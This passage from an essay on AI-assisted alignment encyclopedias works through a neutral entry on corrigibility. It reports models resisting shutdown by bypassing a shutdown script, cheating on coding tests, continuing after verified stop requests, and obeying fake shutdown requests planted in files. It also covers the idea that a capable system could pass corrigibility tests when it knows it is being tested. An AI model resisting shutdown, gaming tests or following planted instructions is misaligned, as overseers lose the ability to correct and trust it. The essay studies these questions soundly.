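The organization that runs the model is the obvious candidate to answer for AI-written entries. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and can change both, so it should publish them, along with the date the model wrote each entry. An operator can answer for the process this way without having read any of the entries. But operators can also stop paying attention. Adair cites a report by the researchers Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson that Grokipedia stopped updating in the spring of 2026. It resumed in late September. For about half a year, a reader who reported an error had little chance of getting it fixed.

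A named reviewer gives readers someone to write to, provided the reviewer has done more than skim the entry. If a 1,500-word entry makes 40 claims that need checking, at five minutes each, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. At the same rate, an entry as long as Grokipedia's on Adair would take more than 12 hours, longer than Andreev's estimate for writing a good explanation from scratch. Because a model can generate extra words almost instantly but the reviewer needs a long time to check them, the editor should set a strict word limit before generating anything.

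The reviewer's line should state what they checked, as in "A compared every figure with its source in November 2026 and did not review the choice of sources." Tetlock's experiments suggest that reviewers should know before they start reading that they will sign the line.

The third possibility is a record that links every claim to the passage that supports it. *Wiki AI*, an essay on what a wiki built around language models could look like, proposes "clear citation trails", ideally reaching back into a model's training data. A useful record for an alignment entry would include the exact sentence from the source, the group of people it describes and the date. A reader who could see the source's sentence about net optimists could catch the 48% mistake in seconds.

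A complete record still leaves out whatever the model didn't cite. If an entry on corrigibility links 30 claims to 30 papers that all take the same side, every link will pass a citation check. Someone has to answer for the selection when a critic asks why a paper is missing, because the record can't explain it. *Wiki AI* raises the possibility that a collective version would need Wikipedia's style of governance, "down to the detailed governance mechanisms". That would again require a community of editors, which the AI was supposed to replace.

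An uncontroversial entry, such as a list of documented cases of models exploiting loopholes, may need only the record and an operator who responds to corrections. A disputed entry also needs a named person who knows the literature well enough to notice what the entry leaves out.

### Do cheap drafts replace the missing writers?

AI models can replace part of the work of human writers. If a model writes 300 entries of 1,500 words and reviewers need 3 hours and 20 minutes for each, reviewing takes 1,000 hours, plus any time spent rewriting. That is far less than the 3,000 hours people would need to write the entries, but still more than Arbital's dozen regulars could have given in a few weeks, and checking somebody else's claims is duller than explaining one's own idea. The project would then be short of reviewers instead of writers. Money may help more with reviewers than it did with writers,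 since an editor can pay by the hour for a defined task.

AI looks more promising for updating entries. Few specialists will volunteer to revise a section on shutdown experiments every three months. A model can search for new papers every week, propose a change to a sentence, and attach the passage that prompted it, so the reviewer has to check one claim instead of 40.

Readers can now also get an explanation of corrigibility from a chatbot without visiting a wiki. Gooen even suggests having a language model go through LongtermWiki and summarise the interesting parts. An unchecked machine-written entry therefore offers little that its readers couldn't generate themselves, apart from a fixed text they can cite. It may also do harm. Vlahos and colleagues note reports of language models citing Grokipedia, and when a chatbot repeats an encyclopedia's mistake, a reader who compares the two will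 think that a second source has confirmed it.

Quick AI drafts could help most with positions that few people are willing to write about. A sceptic about AI risk who won't spend ten hours writing for an alignment encyclopedia might spend one correcting a draft of the case against AI risk, particularly if it contains an error that annoys them. If the sceptic agrees, the editor should publish the corrected version under the sceptic's name and keep the model's draft available so readers can see what changed. If no sceptic will read the draft, it is only a model's guess at what sceptics think, and the editor should not print it as their view.

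## Writing and testing one disputed entry

*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes corrigibility as "An unnatural property to build into an agent" without mentioning that this is disputed. To replace that line with a fair paragraph, an editor must first work out what "unnatural" means, because it could mean at least three things.

### Why corrigibility might be unnatural

For almost any goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a machine that fetches coffee. The machine can't fetch anything after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

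*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) goes further, in passages reprinted from the supplement. It argues that a capable agent solves problems by finding ways around obstacles, and that a developer who wants to change its goal is one more obstacle. It therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and predicts that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin at least one of those properties.

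Their confidence comes partly from a puzzle they failed to solve. Suppose an agent should follow instructions until someone presses a button, and then shut down with as few side effects as possible. It scores points for whichever goal currently applies. If it expects 12 points from working and 10 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If it expects 8 from working, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. The designer can rescale the points so that both options are worth 10, but this works only until the agent's prospects change. After a setback, for example, it might expect only 7 points from working and would again benefit from getting the button pressed. MIRI put the puzzle to mathematicians at several workshops, and nobody had a really good idea. The writers admit that the world has spent far less effort on this problem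 than on string theory.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* is less pessimistic. It agrees that an agent won't be corrigible by default, and that making the agent unsure of its goal doesn't help much, since a very capable agent might take its programmers apart to learn what they wanted and then carry on without them. But it also suggests that corrigibility may have a fairly simple core, which would be the same if aliens were building the AI. A LessWrong comment, *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, attributes to Yudkowsky the views that this core is probably simpler than human values and that training is unlikely to find it because deference is such an unnatural way to think. LessWrong's one-line description leaves out the possibility of a simple core.

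"Unnatural" could therefore mean that agents won't be corrigible unless someone makes them so, that making them corrigible is hard, or that corrigibility conflicts with being capable. The first claim is much easier to defend than the third, and a reader of LessWrong's line can't tell which of the three is meant.

### Christiano's reply and the ship in the lake

In June 2017, Paul Christiano wrote a post that was partly a reply to the Arbital page on the hard problem. He had to assume that Yudkowsky wrote the page because it had no byline. The AI Alignment Forum later republished Christiano's post.

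Christiano accepts that an agent built to bring about some outcome may resist correction, but proposes building a different kind of agent, one that tries to do what its overseer currently wants. People generally want their off switches to work, so this agent would turn off when its overseer pressed the button. It wouldn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict this preference, and a more intelligent agent would predict it more reliably.

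Such an agent might also improve over time. Even if it had only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences, it would know that the overseer wanted that idea to become more accurate, so it would help to correct it. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that developers only have to get close enough to the intended behaviour for the system to move towards it. He concedes that the argument isn't formal, and that an agent which learned corrigibility in training could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

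Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks those unfamiliar situations are the main problem. The task is like building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when it can be tested only on a lake. The builders will quickly fix the leaks, but after that, more tests on the lake won't help, and they'll need a theory of what storms and salt do to ships. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change after it has spent years doing research and redesigning itself. Worse, training a system not to show a fault may only hide it. Gillen agrees that finding and fixing problems improves the odds a little, but thinks the approach is almost guaranteed to fail in the end.

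The two sides also define corrigibility differently. Christiano uses the word in "the broadest possible sense", which includes keeping people informed and helping them stay in control of their resources. Hudson (2024), in *Simplifying Corrigibility*, argues for a much narrower definition, under which an agent is corrigible if it doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown. Someone could consistently think that the narrow property is easy to build and the broad one is unnatural, so the writer of an entry has to specify which one is meant.

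### What later theory adds

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof for each side. The first shows that an agent which maximises a single stream of reward can't meet all five standard conditions for corrigibility across a broad class of situations. The second avoids this result by giving the agent several rewards in a strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the rewards for safety. Corrigibility can fairly be called "unnatural" in the first kind of agent, but not in every possible design.

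*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into a version that accepts updates. In one experiment, language models had to write code that passed a series of tests, and they cheated about 90% of the time. When prompted to pursue the converted goal, they stopped trying to avoid being shut down for cheating. This result is encouraging, but a prompt that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones.

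*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) doesn't fit either camp. Elliott Thornley had proved, under six assumptions, that an agent which expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a request to stop gives the agent new information. If the agent cares about people at all, an urgent request should make it suspect that carrying on would be disastrous. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it on command. Pessimists can answer that a future agent may not care about people, but Thorstad wants them to defend that assumption. The argument covers only cases where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, so it is narrower than the dispute over corrigibility.

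Thorstad also complains that one proposed solution makes agents less useful. It trains them to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so they often miss rewards that take longer to collect. This gives some support to the pessimists, who predicted a conflict between corrigibility and capability, though other solutions may reduce capability less.

### What models do when someone tells them to stop

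In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad summarises, thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they were told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction was given priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to shut down, or why, ended the resistance completely in three leading models.

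*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. Each test inserted a shutdown request partway through a recording of programming work and asked a model to respond. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on three sets of tasks, or about 2% overall. Some continued even after confirming the signature, often to finish the job.

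The results were very different when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. The right response to these requests was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without the check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
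| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

*These figures are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.*

Gemini looks very corrigible in the first two columns, but it would also stop for almost anyone who could plant a sentence in a file. An entry shouldn't equate obeying shutdown requests with corrigibility.

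Christiano's side can point out that clear instructions from a verified operator nearly always work. The supplement's writers can reply that they predicted resistance long before anyone observed it, and that their claim is about much more capable systems. Neither experiment tests that claim. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent which manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score. They also note that they tested only goals given in the task, not goals the models might have picked up in training. The entry should therefore present the evidence as a report on current models, with a date.

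### Four drafts of the same paragraph

Each draft below is about 80 words long. Ana Ruiz and Ben Osei are invented specialists. Ana thinks corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent, and Ben doesn't.

The first is in the consensus voice:

> A corrigible AI system lets its developers correct it or shut it down. An agent that cares only about achieving some goal has a reason to resist, because it is less likely to succeed if people switch it off or change the goal. Researchers disagree about whether training can reliably overcome this incentive. Some call corrigibility unnatural for a capable agent, while others expect a nearly corrigible system to help people make it more corrigible. Current models usually stop when a verified operator tells them to.

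A newcomer can learn what the dispute is about from this entry in half a minute, and the editor can update the last sentence without asking anyone's permission. The second sentence needs the word "only". Without it, the sentence would cover agents that also care about what people want, and Thorstad and Christiano would both object. But the entry names nobody and doesn't explain why a nearly corrigible system would help, so a reader who doubts either view has nothing to follow up.

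The second draft is a signed survey:

> An agent that wants only a particular outcome has a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky and his colleagues conclude that corrigibility runs against the kind of planning that makes an agent capable. Christiano hopes to avoid the problem by training agents to do what their overseers want, which includes accepting correction. Such agents might also help to fix their own flaws. But Gillen points out that tests on today's systems can't show whether this willingness would survive in far more capable ones.
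>
> Ana Ruiz

This draft connects the arguments, so the reader can follow the exchange and look up the people in it. Ana also has to answer for the result. But a reader who doesn't know Ana's opinions may not notice how they affected the wording.

The third draft is a pair of signed arguments:

> Planning well means finding ways around obstacles. To an agent with a goal, a person who wants to change that goal is an obstacle. Training can make a weak system defer, but a stronger one will find the exceptions. Corrigibility is unnatural.
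>
> Ana Ruiz

> People want their off switches to work, and even a crude model of people can predict that. An agent that tries to do what we want will therefore let us correct it, and will help us find its mistakes. Greater intelligence makes this easier.
>
> Ben Osei

Both arguments are stronger here than in the survey because each author believes what they are writing. But Ana describes an agent with a fixed goal, while Ben describes one that tries to do what people want, so both could be right about the agent they have in mind. A beginner who reads the two paragraphs will probably side with the more persuasive one and miss this difference.

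The fourth draft is a shared summary followed by signed positions:

> An agent that wants only a particular outcome has a reason to resist correction. Both authors accept this. They disagree about whether training can give a highly capable agent a different kind of goal that lasts. No experiment has tested such an agent.
>
> Probably not. Training rewards behavior we can see, and a capable agent can behave well for the wrong reasons. (Ana Ruiz)
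>
> Probably. An agent that is roughly right about what we want will help us correct the rest. (Ben Osei)

This version states the crux, which the reader would otherwise have to work out. To make room, it leaves out most of the argument. It also takes the most work to produce, since Ana and Ben have to agree on every word of the summary and either can delay it. It has no place for someone like Thorstad unless the editor adds a third position. For this claim it is probably the best opening, provided each position links to a full-length signed entry or to a lens on the same page. The consensus draft would be a reasonable substitute if the editor can't find a second author.

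### Two standards of neutrality

An article was unbiased under Sanger's November 2000 guidelines for Nupedia if readers found it difficult or impossible to work out its author's view, according to the blog post *A neutral point of view?* (2011). Due weight is a different standard, and an article can meet either one and fail the other.

For example, an article on the Earth that follows the principle of due weight will give almost no space to the idea that the Earth is flat, so every reader will know what the author thinks. The author could hide this by giving both views equal space, but that would mislead readers about the evidence.

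The same conflict can arise over corrigibility. Suppose an editor finds 20 serious works on whether corrigibility is unnatural, and 15 say that it is. Under due weight, that side would get about 60 words of an 80-word paragraph. Most readers would then guess that the author agrees with the 15, even if the author is Ben. If each side got 40 words, readers couldn't tell which one the author agrees with, but the minority would get twice its share.

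An editor can test the wording separately from the space each side gets. Ana and Ben each write the whole paragraph under the same limits, 60 words for one side and 20 for the other, and readers guess who wrote which version. If the readers do no better than chance, the wording is neutral, and any remaining tilt comes from the literature.

This still requires a count of the literature, and the result depends on where the editor looks. LessWrong's wiki page on corrigibility links to more than 100 posts, but these include an untitled draft and several that barely mention the subject. People who post there are also more likely than most researchers to take the problem seriously. A search of philosophy journals would produce a different ratio. Johnson and colleagues warn that there is no neutral body of knowledge to compare an article with, and advise researchers to explain why they chose their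 baseline. The editor should count at least two collections and publish both results. If the collections favor different sides, it is reasonable to give each side roughly equal space for now, with a note explaining why.

A reader can find some omissions without counting. For example, the wiki page explains at length why corrigibility is difficult but never describes Christiano's argument, even though it links to his post.

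### Four checks before publication

**Each camp checks the description of its own view.** The editor sends Christiano's supporters only the sentences about Christiano and asks whether they would change anything within the same number of words. Critics often get details of a view wrong even when they are trying to be fair. For example, *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues against the optimists, carefully sets out what it calls Christiano's mechanism, in which training that rewards deference may make corrigibility stable. But in Christiano's 2017 post, the stability comes mainly from the agent's own wish to help its overseer correct it. A supporter would probably notice this difference, which an outside referee might miss. Christiano may also have changed his mind since then, so the sentence should say "argued in 2017" unless he confirms that he still holds the view.

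**Blind readers can test an entry by guessing its author's side.** The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which people try to state an opponent's position so well that readers can't tell them from a real supporter. An editor can use this test on signed positions. If Ana and Ben have signed opposing ones, Ana writes her own version of Ben's argument, and readers who know the field try to pick out the real one. If they can't, Ana understands the view well enough to survey it. The editor can also test a survey by asking readers to guess which side its author is on.

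The test needs enough readers to detect a tilt reliably. If 20 readers guess at random between two sides, 15 or more will be right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the text reveals the author's side. But if the text tilts enough to give each reader a 70% chance of guessing correctly, 20 readers would reach 15 correct guesses only 42% of the time, so the editor would usually miss the problem. If there are 50 readers and the text fails when 32 or more guess correctly, the editor would catch the tilt about 86% of the time and would wrongly fail a neutral text about 3% of the time.

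An editor should trace every claim to its source and read beyond the matching sentence. The conclusion of *ShutdownMod* gives non-compliance for Fable 5 as at or below 0.3% "in all settings", but this figure applies only to tests with the signature check. Without the check, Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time on one set of tasks, so an editor who copied the conclusion accurately could still mislead readers. Similarly, anyone who takes the Schlatter figures from Thorstad should check them in the original paper before printing them.

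**Set a review date.** For the sentence about current models, it should be no more than three months away.

Johnson and colleagues recommend measuring neutrality in several ways and reporting all the results, because no single measure is correct. They also distinguish between problems in a sentence, such as a loaded verb, problems in an article, such as a missing argument, and problems across a whole subject, such as a lopsided choice of topics.

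Automatic tools for checking tone need to be used with caution. Software that rates text as positive or negative would probably mark down all four drafts for words such as "resist" and "flaws", which the subject makes hard to avoid. Models trained on Wikipedia's own corrections can detect a biased tone in Wikipedia articles, but may mistake another publication's style for bias.

### Scoring the signed survey

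Ana's survey looks fair at first reading. Of the seven check results below, the first five come from counting, and the last two are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of space for each side | Between 40% and 60% | 57% pessimists, 43% optimists | Pass |
| Claims that their sources support | All | 5 of 5 | Pass |
| Disputed claims with a named holder | All | 3 of 4 | Fail |
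| Neutral verbs for introducing views | All | 1 of 3 | Fail |
| Main positions included | All | 2 of 3 | Fail |
| Supporters who approve their side's wording | At least 2 of 3 on each side | 3 of 3 pessimists, 1 of 3 optimists | Fail |
| Blind readers who guess Ana's side | Fewer than 32 of 50 | 34 of 50 | Fail |

The first check leaves out the opening sentence because it belongs to both sides. Of the other 68 words, 39 present the pessimists' case and 29 present Christiano's. The 40–60% range assumes that the counts of the literature were inconclusive. A ratio of three to one would have changed the pass mark, and Ana's draft might have failed.

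The draft's worst problem is its verbs. Christiano "hopes", while Gillen "points out", which implies that Gillen is right. The sentence about agents fixing their own flaws isn't attributed to anyone, so it could be Ana's speculation. The draft also omits Thorstad. An editor who measured only space and sources would have published it.

It would be a mistake to add these results up. Ana passed two checks out of seven, but a text that passed six and failed only on sources would be worse. The editor should give Ana the whole table, with the particular words that need changing, as Johnson and colleagues advise people who criticise Wikipedia articles to do. The repairs take a few minutes:

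> An agent that wants only a particular outcome has a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky and his colleagues argue that corrigibility therefore runs against capable planning. Christiano argued in 2017 that agents trained to do what their overseers want would accept correction and help to fix their own flaws. Gillen replies that tests on today's systems can't show whether this would last in far more capable ones. Thorstad argues that the case for pessimism rests on assumptions that still need defending.
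>
> Ana Ruiz

The revised paragraph is one word shorter and now names who holds each disputed claim. It ends with Thorstad's view instead of Gillen's, which may bias it slightly in the other direction. To find out, the editor needs to test it on 50 new readers, because the first group already knows what to look for.

### Signs that an entry has gone wrong

Readers and editors can spot many failures without running any tests:

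| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| A disputed claim appears as fact | Nobody's name is attached, and a quick search finds a specialist who rejects it |
| The definition decides the dispute | "Corrigible" means only obeying an off switch, or includes every kind of helpfulness |
| The wording favors one side | One side "shows" and "points out" while the other "hopes" and "claims" |
| A critic has written the other side's case | The argument doesn't appear in anything its supporters have published |
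| A position is missing | The entry links to a paper but never mentions what it argues |
| The compromise has no supporters | The entry calls corrigibility "somewhat unnatural" and cites nobody |
| The evidence doesn't reach the claim | Tests on current models support a sentence about all capable agents |
| Nobody is maintaining the entry | It discusses "current models" without a date |

### What should reopen the entry

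The editor should also decide which new results would lead to an early review. Biyani and colleagues suggest two experiments. One would let agents influence whether anyone sends a shutdown request, and the other would test models that researchers have trained to have bad goals. Either would bear more directly on the dispute than the existing tests.

Before the results arrive, the editor can ask both camps what they would conclude from each outcome. Ben might agree that widespread sabotage of the shutdown mechanism, despite clear instructions, would count against the basin argument. Ana might not accept good behavior as evidence for it. Gillen expects that a sufficiently capable system could pass tests of corrigibility if it knew it was being tested. Biyani and colleagues have made some progress by basing tests on recordings of real developers. Outside AI judges found that these looked much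 less like evaluations than tests based on standard benchmarks did, though that doesn't show what the tested models noticed.

If Ana says that no test on a current model could change her mind, the entry should report this and her reasons. Readers would then know that a year of reassuring results may not bring the two sides closer to agreement.
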